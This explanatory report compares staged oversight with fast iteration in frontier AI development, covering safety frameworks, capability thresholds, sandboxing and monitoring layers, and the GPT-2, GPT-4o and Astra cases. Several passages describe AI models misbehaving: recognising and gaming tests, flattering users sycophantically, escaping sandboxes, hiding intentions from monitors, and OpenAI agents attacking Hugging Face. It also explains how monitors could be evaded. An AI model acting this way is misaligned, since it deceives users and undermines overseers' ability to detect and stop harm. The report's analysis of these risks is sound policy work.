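# Staged oversight and fast iteration in frontier AI development: how they compare and what reduces serious incidents

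## What is staged oversight, and what is it compared with?

Staged oversight is a way of developing AI in steps, with a safety review before each step that gives a model more capability, access or users. This report concerns its use for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The usual alternative is fast iteration, in which the developer releases models often, reviews them lightly beforehand, and relies on experience in use to find and correct faults. Most developers do some of each, but they differ over how much review should come first, what kind it should be, and when it should happen.

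A gate is a decision point that a model may pass only if stated evidence or safeguards are in place. Where gates can be placed depends on how a frontier model is developed.

### From training run to public release

Development begins with pretraining. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A gate before pretraining is the earliest possible and the most awkward, because the developer has nothing to test yet and has to forecast what the model will be able to do. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI recommend making such forecasts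 from scaling laws, the regularities that link a model's size and computing power to its performance.

During training, the developer can stop at intervals to test the model. For example, in 2024 the South Korean internet company Naver aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their safety policies, records that Naver replaced this rule in July 2026 with assessments before and after launch.

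Reinforcement learning comes next, as part of a phase that developers call post-training. The developer rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones, based on human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is right. Developers alternate between this training and testing until the model meets their specification, so a gate is easy to add. A gate here is also useful because a developer who tested only at the end of pretraining would miss abilities that the model acquired afterwards. Bengio and colleagues note that gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training.

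Testing is one stage of oversight, and its results also inform decisions at other stages about whether to proceed. Developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack, or automate AI research. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and more often exploit loopholes in the tests. This makes the results harder to trust, and a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

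The developer's own staff and systems then start using the model. This internal deployment may precede public release or replace it, so a gate that controls only public release gives no protection against harm at this point. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve company policies. It quotes OpenAI's policy, which requires the company to have safeguards in place before it deploys a model with "High" capability, and during development for a model with "Critical" capability, whatever its plans for release. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

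External deployment gives customers or the public access to the model. A developer that runs the model as an online service can watch how people use it, restrict it, or withdraw it. A developer that publishes the model's weights, the numerical values that training produces, loses that control, because anyone can download and alter a copy. The last possible gate therefore comes before the weights are published, whereas an online service can have further gates after release. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, developers run lighter evaluations at trigger points that they may define by computing power, stage of development or user access.

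### The range between the two

At one extreme, a developer would wait for strong evidence at each of these steps, and might also need approval from someone outside the company. At the other, it would release new versions as soon as it had them and fix what users complained about. OpenAI's approach, which it has long called "iterative deployment", falls in between. The company releases models early to learn from their use, as in fast iteration, but it expands capability and access in steps.

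The same event can look like either staged oversight or fast iteration. Suppose a company gives a model to a thousand outside testers a month before releasing it to everyone else. The month works as a gate if the testers' findings can delay the wider release. If they can't, the company has only added a period of early use and perhaps some bug reports.

No developer has a stated policy of "unconstrained" development. All twelve policies that METR compared contain safeguards for deployment. Zhang and colleagues report that seventeen companies in China, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to assess the safety of models before making them public. Companies under pressure may act differently from what they have written. Still, arguing against staged oversight in practice means arguing for fewer, later or less demanding gates, and a fair comparison should set those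 against the gates that a more cautious developer would want.

### Where the idea came from

OpenAI ran the best-known early trial of staged release in 2019. It held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that produced passable prose from a short prompt, while it studied the risks. The company published four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of such systems, says OpenAI delayed the full release to check the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let the public get used to large language models.

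The plan could have worked as a gate, because OpenAI wrote in August 2019 that a research partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its intention to release the largest model. OpenAI went ahead with the release. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the scores were 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release. A centre at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but this was a demonstration rather than a case of actual misuse. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it added that it could not be aware of all threats.

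It is hard to learn much from that result, because we would expect no known misuse whether the staging had worked or the model had been too weak to be worth misusing. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely once such models wrote more reliably and coherently.

OpenAI was also not the only source of such models. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times the size of the one OpenAI was still withholding. But Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted staged release for their own models. Stability AI tried staged release in 2022, offering its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that the weights leaked after 12 days.

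GPT-2's steps followed the size of the model and a rough timetable. Later policies, generally called safety frameworks, tied the steps to what a model can do. In them, a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September of that year. Anthropic has revised it many times since, and in February 2026 dropped its original pledge to pause.

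Their core is the if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) presented this as a way to prepare for risks without slowing development unnecessarily. A fuller version from that December (Karnofsky, 2024) adds that the developer will delay deployment if necessary. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use biological weapons, then the developer will strengthen its security, restrict access and monitor use in real time.

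The commitment is attractive partly because people who disagree about when such a capability will arrive can still agree on what should happen when it does. Until then, the commitment requires little beyond the testing. The hard part for the developer is noticing X in time and having Y ready.

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues for releasing risk-management practices early and improving them through use, rather than waiting for perfect rules before acting. This applies fast iteration to the safeguards, and a developer can favour it while wanting the models themselves to be released slowly and carefully.

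At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework, and four more joined them later. Twelve have done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Zhu dates the first versions of seven of these frameworks to February 2025, when the next summit was held in Paris, and still counted twelve developers with frameworks in September 2026. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six other signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

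These numbers measure how common it has become to publish frameworks, not how well the frameworks work. Bengio and colleagues call their effectiveness uncertain, partly because outsiders have so far done little to assess whether developers comply.

### Serious incidents and near misses

A serious incident is an event in which an AI system, or someone using it, causes substantial harm or breaches a real outside system. A near miss is a failure that could have become a serious incident but was stopped or did little harm.

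Suppose a developer tests an AI agent, a model that can act on a computer by itself, on hacking exercises inside a sealed network. If the agent gets out and breaks into another company's server, that is a serious incident, even if the developer meant no harm. If the agent tries to get out and a firewall stops it, that is a near miss. If the agent only shows that it is good at hacking during the exercise, that is neither an incident nor a near miss, because the test was meant to reveal such capabilities.

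Near misses provide information about the same weaknesses that lead to serious incidents, but counts of them can mislead. A company that installs better monitoring will find more near misses, so its record will look worse even as its practice improves. Serious incidents are harder to overlook, especially when an outside victim notices, but they are also rarer, so it is difficult to tell a real decline from luck.

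### Three claims that people run together

People who say that constraints work may mean that constraints make a model safer. Researchers can test this on a single model by comparing its behaviour with and without a safeguard, or by attacking it. For example, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers reported falling success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker crafts an input to get around a model's safeguards. The models had become safer in this respect but were still far from safe, since attackers who had ten attempts succeeded about half the time.

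Constraints that make a model safer do not necessarily reduce serious incidents at the developer that adopts them. The number of incidents depends on both the rate per task and the number of tasks. If a safeguard halves the chance that a task ends in an incident, and the developer responds by letting the model do three times as many tasks, incidents rise by half. Some incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights or an escape from a badly configured test, also have little to do with how the model behaves for customers. A developer might also prevent incidents by isolating a model better, without making the model itself any safer. Evidence that constraints reduce incidents therefore has to come from incident records, compared with the amount and kind of use.

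The most ambitious claim is that constraints reduce serious incidents across the industry, which also depends on how other developers behave. If one company delays a model and its customers move to a rival with weaker safeguards, the cautious company's record improves, but the industry may have more serious incidents overall. Delay also gains only limited time when others can catch up, and Bengio and colleagues put models with freely downloadable weights less than a year behind the leading closed ones. But one company's restraint can also spread, as when some groups copied OpenAI's staged release in 2019.

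*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) points out that once prevention has failed somewhere, developers have no agreed path for escalating an emergency and no common knowledge of what the others would do when their internal triggers fire. A company may hold back its own model at a gate while its competitors remain unaware of the danger that led it to do so.

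## How does a gate work, from capability test to release?

A gate is a series of judgements, and an error in any of them can lead the developer to pass a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have a gate against chemical and biological weapons, so it is a useful example of how the steps fit together.

### The threat and the threshold

The developer first writes a threat scenario describing who might cause harm with the model and how. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July) has two for chemical and biological weapons. In one, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, use the model to make a known type of weapon. In the other, a team with millions of dollars uses it to develop a new type, without having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need.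 Safeguards that stop the first group may not stop the second, so Anthropic treats the two scenarios separately.

Companies set gates only for the threats they list, and their lists differ. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A risk qualifies if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI handles persuasion outside this framework, whereas Google includes harmful manipulation on an exploratory basis. Anthropic has thresholds for sabotage by misaligned models and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Its risk reports can cover other threats, however. The same model could therefore trigger a gate at one company and not at another.

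The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the scenario becomes realistic. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" by the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. In version 3.1, published in April 2026, Google added lower "tracked capability levels" for models that could cause significant but not severe harm.

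The exact wording of a threshold can determine whether a gate ever closes. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if "effective" computing power (raw power adjusted for better algorithms) normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

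Since July, however, Anthropic has not counted progress as doubled if other obstacles cancel out a large speedup from AI tools. The company argues that progress may well continue at the same pace in that case. But a model could then do much of the research without crossing the threshold, as long as it could not replace the whole staff. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

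### Tests and the safety margin

Next, the developer tests whether the model has reached the threshold. It can't let anyone build a real weapon to test the model, so it uses substitutes such as expert questions and simulated tasks.

A model may perform worse in a test than it would for a determined user. METR therefore counts full elicitation among the common elements of safety policies. This means drawing out the model's best performance, for example by giving it tools, more computing time or several attempts. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, it will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An attacker who can make ten attempts and recognise a good answer therefore has about a 65% chance of success, while a tester who allows one attempt reports 10%.

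Even a careful developer can run tests that understate what a model can do. In a 2024 review of its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had not let models make repeated attempts or reason step by step. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated the models as a result.

Google accepts that its tests for dangerous abilities need to be conservative, because outsiders may work harder than its own testers to draw those abilities out. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to work harder than Google at using Google's models to improve AI. For that threshold, it may therefore look at how much its own research has sped up, as well as at test scores.

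A test can also make a harmless model look dangerous. A model may answer questions about pathogens well but be of little help with the practical work, and a developer who relies on the score alone will hold it back. If 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones, the developer will hold back nine dangerous models and nine harmless ones, and release one dangerous model. A stricter test might catch the tenth dangerous model, but it would also flag more harmless ones.

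The developer also needs a margin, because a model keeps improving between tests. Anthropic's original policy set a sixfold margin in effective computing power, which put the warning level at one-sixth of the threshold. Suppose the company tested a model at every fourfold increase. A model just under the warning level at one test would be just under two-thirds of the threshold at the next, so the company would still have time to prepare.

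Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, and its techniques couldn't predict the margin with confidence. In October 2024 it replaced the figure with informal estimates. This seems a reasonable response to weak measurements, but it also makes it harder to say that the company has used up its margin.

Google instead sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical capability level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If Google judges that the model is still far off and the risks are acceptable, the plan may consist of moving the alert threshold. This is sometimes the right way to correct an oversensitive test, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether Google moved the threshold for a good reason or because it was convenient.

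Test results are sometimes inconclusive. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model rather than rely on those assessments alone.

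A developer can also treat a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise. According to the announcement of the International AI Safety Report (2026), several companies did this in 2025, releasing new models with stronger safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This approach lets fewer dangerous models through, but it also means adding some safeguards that aren't needed.

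### Safeguards and the decision

Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer needs particular safeguards before it can go ahead. To guard against the weapons that amateurs might make, Anthropic uses classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. It also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, or ways round the safeguards, and protects the model's weights against theft. Google recommends what it calls Security Level 2+ for the weights. This starts from the second level on a scale by RAND, an American research organisation, and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response.

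The developer then has to judge whether these measures are enough. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The argument can draw on how well the safeguards resist attack, how many people will have access, how often people have attempted such misuse, and how well other companies protect similar models.

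This testing is limited because testers can only try the attacks they think of. Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The system should help, though Anthropic judged the comparison itself. Strict filters also block legitimate biologists, so developers exempt some trusted users, and each exemption adds an account that an attacker could steal.

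Companies differ in who weighs the evidence and makes the decision. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees leadership's decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the decision. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the new tracked levels and tighter security but finds the governance section thin and the framework still reliant on internal judgement.

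At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people with the final say are also responsible for the company's commercial success, which may incline them to approve a model whose safety is in doubt. A safety team with the final say might be too cautious, since it would be blamed for a disaster but not for holding back a useful model.

Where the risk assessors sit within the company also matters. Darth Sahara (2026) reported on the Russian technology site iXBT (*Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*) that Google was moving 90 specialists in Gemini's risks from DeepMind to its public policy division, starting in September. The assessors could gain some distance from the people who build the models, but they would also work alongside the people who manage the company's relations with governments.

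### Access, monitoring and withdrawal

A developer that decides to release a powerful model often starts with a small group, which means a faulty safeguard will affect fewer people. On 30 September 2026, Google gave its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a restricted group at first, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But vetted testers rarely include anyone who wants to build a weapon, so a trial without incidents is better evidence about accidents than about misuse.

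Google's framework also lets the company give a model to a few trusted testers before the full assessment is done, if the governance function considers the remaining risk acceptable. This makes sense if the testers are helping to find out what the model can do. But if the model proves more dangerous than expected, people outside the company will already have access to it.

After release, the developer monitors how people use the model. Under a plan Anthropic described in 2024, classifiers would filter conversations as they happened, and a slower system would review them afterward. In that review, a small model would pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. When the company found a new jailbreak, it would patch the filter or adjust the model's instructions as a temporary fix. Such a system can still miss an attacker who spreads harmless-looking questions over several accounts, and it can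 flag a student who asks an alarming question for an essay.

The developer may then have to restrict or withdraw the model, which it can do only if it runs the model as a service. Google says monitoring may lead it to update a safety case and send the revised case for review, but it doesn't specify which findings would make it withdraw a model. Once a model is released, customers may build products on it, so a mistaken withdrawal does more harm than a mistaken delay would have, and the company has a stronger motive to wait for certainty.

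### The three frameworks compared

The companies combine these steps differently. OpenAI's policy ties safeguards to two levels of capability. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research; also a report due every three to six months | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | Alert, critical or tracked levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
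| What the company has to do | Publish a Risk Report that weighs risks against benefits; maintain the protections it describes or report changes | Put in place safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level and secure the weights; make a safety case at critical levels |
| At which stage | On a regular schedule, with extra analysis for a significantly more capable public model or a significantly riskier internal one | High: before deployment. Critical: during development as well | Misuse: before external release. AI research and misalignment: before high-risk internal use as well |
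| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Main exceptions | Must delay only in two scenarios that depend on competitors | May adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May skip the full assessment for a few trusted testers; may accept weaker measures if rivals' models pose similar risks |

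Of the three, OpenAI's is the most like an ordinary gate, because a given level of capability sets a condition for the next step. To use its exception for competitors, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective".

Anthropic's current policy relies more on regular public reporting. The Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant releases, but the company publishes Risk Reports on a separate schedule rather than with each model. The reports cover all of Anthropic's public models, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those it has reported on before. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". It says it will try not to lower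 goals just because it has missed them.

External review is required if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to assess the risk. It is also required if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which shares oversight of the policy with the board, asks for it. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have already approved the report, so a critical review might embarrass Anthropic without delaying anything. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust see the report, and may require this later.

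Since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, its promises to delay have also depended on its competitors. It promises to delay a model that has passed the automated-research threshold if the company has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic doesn't match. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

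Google's policy requires misuse safeguards only for external release, because Google thinks background checks and access limits deal well enough with employees who might misuse a model. Google could therefore use a model that was very good at hacking internally without a misuse review, although it would still have to protect the model's weights. Google has a separate check for models that might undermine human control. Once a model is capable enough of stealth and of understanding its own situation, Google assesses high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research.

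All three texts keep changing. In September 2026, Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, counted four editions of Google's framework in 23 months. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but the new version does not seem to have appeared by mid-November. OpenAI was still using the old levels on 5 November, when it rated a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties, including those under the European Union's AI Act, and OpenAI intends to use it alongside the Preparedness Framework rather than as a replacement.

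### OpenAI's three stages and four layers

OpenAI published a fuller account of its practice, *Managing frontier AI risk*, in November 2026. It divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before the model moves from one to the next. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes (sealed computing environments). In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access.

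The company says it has four layers of protection: sandboxing, monitoring, alignment and system-level controls. Alignment here means that the model itself tends to act as intended, and the controls limit what it can do if it doesn't.

How much OpenAI relies on each layer changes as the model advances. During training it can't yet rely on the model's alignment, so it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. Each sandbox restricts what the model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and a further barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. To test these barriers against attackers of about the right ability, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

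Employees can't do much practical work with an isolated model. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports that when OpenAI deploys a model internally, the model may gain access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, controls and real-time monitoring, and watches for attempts to get round restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised places. Moving a model from research to internal use may therefore raise the risk more than releasing it to the public, even though nobody outside the company sees that move.

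Using several layers makes sense because each of them sometimes fails. If four layers each missed a dangerous action one time in ten, and failed independently, all four would miss it once in 10,000 times. But the failures may well be related, since a model that hides its intentions could look well aligned in the review and also escape a monitor that reads its reasoning. OpenAI tries to measure how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, which it calls monitorability. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves the plan out. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the company concluded from the incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

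It's less clear how strict the reviews are. OpenAI says it decides at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient, and that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open which decisions the group must see. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, but the guidelines it published on 29 September covered only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

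The company can also stop a running model. IT之家 describes a "control room" that can halt research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. But someone has to notice the problem first, and in August OpenAI's target was to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. An agent can do a lot in half an hour, so faster alerts would probably help more than a faster stop.

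### GPT-6 Astra at the gate

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was developing in the summer of 2026, went through several of these steps for the threat of cyberattack. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model counts as Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

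On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. It said it had not classified Astra as Critical, but it acted on the possibility, as it had with biology in 2025, and paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, stronger encryption of the weights, and more monitoring. As of 18 August, OpenAI had not yet moved the paused work to the more secure systems.

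Astra had no public users, so a rule covering only release would have let OpenAI keep using it internally during testing. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development only once a model reaches Critical, so the company went further than the text required by tightening them at "cannot rule out".

OpenAI later published a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* summarizes it as outlining the model's critical cybersecurity capabilities, stronger alignment, stronger safeguards against misuse and expanded monitoring. Under the policy, OpenAI may release a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough. The controls OpenAI added in August limited what Astra could reach but did not change its hacking ability.

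OpenAI said in August that, before deploying Astra, it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model's cyber capabilities. It also said it would give outside testers guidance and security measures so that they could examine the riskier abilities safely.

If outside testers switched off a model's misuse filters and found that it sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment in a simulated hacking exercise, they still wouldn't know how often it would do this with the filters on. The result would matter more for vetted users who work with fewer restrictions. It would also reveal a problem that a capability threshold can't catch, because the Critical level concerns what a model is able to do, not what it does without being told to. Filters designed to refuse dangerous requests may not help when there is no such request, and the developer then needs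 good alignment, limits on what the model can reach, and monitoring of its actions.

OpenAI has since held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It has also widened access to hacking tools in stages. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November the company gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in its programme for authorised security work, and planned to extend access to all approved customers in the programme over the following weeks. On the same day, it opened the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to everyone in the programme. OpenAI's researchers had already used the new model to find many unknown flaws in widely used software, and the software's developers had begun to fix them. If OpenAI had not let anyone use the model, those flaws might have remained unfixed until someone else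 found them.

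## What is the case for fast iteration?

The case for fast iteration begins with the burden of proof. Adam Thierer, an American technology-policy analyst, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to experiment with new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Society can deal with lesser problems as they appear, in his view. He thinks a society that plans around worst cases will miss out on the best outcomes. An oversight gate reverses this default by putting the burden of proof on the developer.

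OpenAI reaches a similar position because its view of how AI progresses has changed. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks) to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers could only rehearse for that moment, and it made sense to treat weak models with more caution than their abilities warranted, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

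Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reported his complaint that the post biases OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That would put an even heavier burden of proof on those urging caution than Thierer does. OpenAI's framework is stricter than this for models with High capability. But Brundage has a point about where the argument leads, because evidence of danger is hardest to get before anyone has used the model.

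The argument also depends on the next system resembling the current one. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi called OpenAI's post a strong document given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them.

### Faults that tests miss

Developers can't foresee everything that people will do with a model, or everything a model will do when it works for days on a real task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods. During internal use, it behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI says it paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored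 limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

This is good evidence that use reveals faults, but weaker evidence for releasing quickly, because few people had access and the company was watching them and could stop the model. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, but it also served as a check before wider release. Supporters of fast iteration and of staged oversight both favor learning from use, but they disagree about how many people should be exposed while the developer is learning.

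Defenders of fast release are right that small trials can't find rare faults. Suppose a fault harms one user in 100,000 each day. With a thousand testers, it would appear on average once every 100 days, whereas with 500 million users it would appear 5,000 times on the first day. But a million users would already produce about ten cases a day, which may be enough to notice the problem, and the other 499 million would gain nothing from being exposed at the same time.

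More users don't help if the developer is measuring the wrong thing. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change rewarded the model during training for answers users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably increased sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

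OpenAI ran its standard tests of ability and behaviour on the new version before launch, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like it. Some of the experts who talked to the model before launch said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no launch test for it. The company decided to launch based on the measurements, despite the experts' unease.

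OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night as a quick remedy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The old model was fully back about five days after the first users received the new one.

Defenders of fast iteration see this as the method working as it should. A fault got past an extensive review, real use exposed it within days, and OpenAI reversed the change. The company also learned that many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A laboratory test probably would not have revealed that.

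Critics can point out that the warning came before the launch. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the people who had tried the model. The A/B test was also a poor check for this fault, since a flattering model tends to score well with users. A larger trial of the same kind would have measured users' approval more precisely but still missed the problem. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and restoring the old model did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

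It is not obvious that OpenAI should have listened to its testers. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that the company had hundreds of signals to check before release, and observed that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. Testers may also feel uneasy about harmless updates, and we don't know how often OpenAI's did. If OpenAI had held back every update that felt slightly off to someone, it might have released very few.

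OpenAI responded mostly by adding review before launch, which moved its practice some way towards staged oversight. It committed to treating deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an "alpha" phase for volunteers. It did not change its mind about iteration, and still expected real use to keep revealing subtle faults that tests miss.

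### Small steps and the record of software

Another argument is that frequent small releases are safer than rare large ones. If each of 100 changes to a program has a 1% chance of containing a fault, a release that combines them has about a 63% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The expected number of faults is one whether the changes are released together or separately. But if they are released separately, engineers know which change caused a failure and can remove it without losing the other 99.

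The best evidence for fast iteration comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme on software delivery that has been part of Google Cloud since 2018. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) describes the four measures used in DORA's first study in 2014: how often a team releases changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how often a change fails, and how quickly the team recovers. The early research suggested that software became more reliable when teams made smaller releases far more often. At the time, many companies released software about once a year and still suffered serious disruption.

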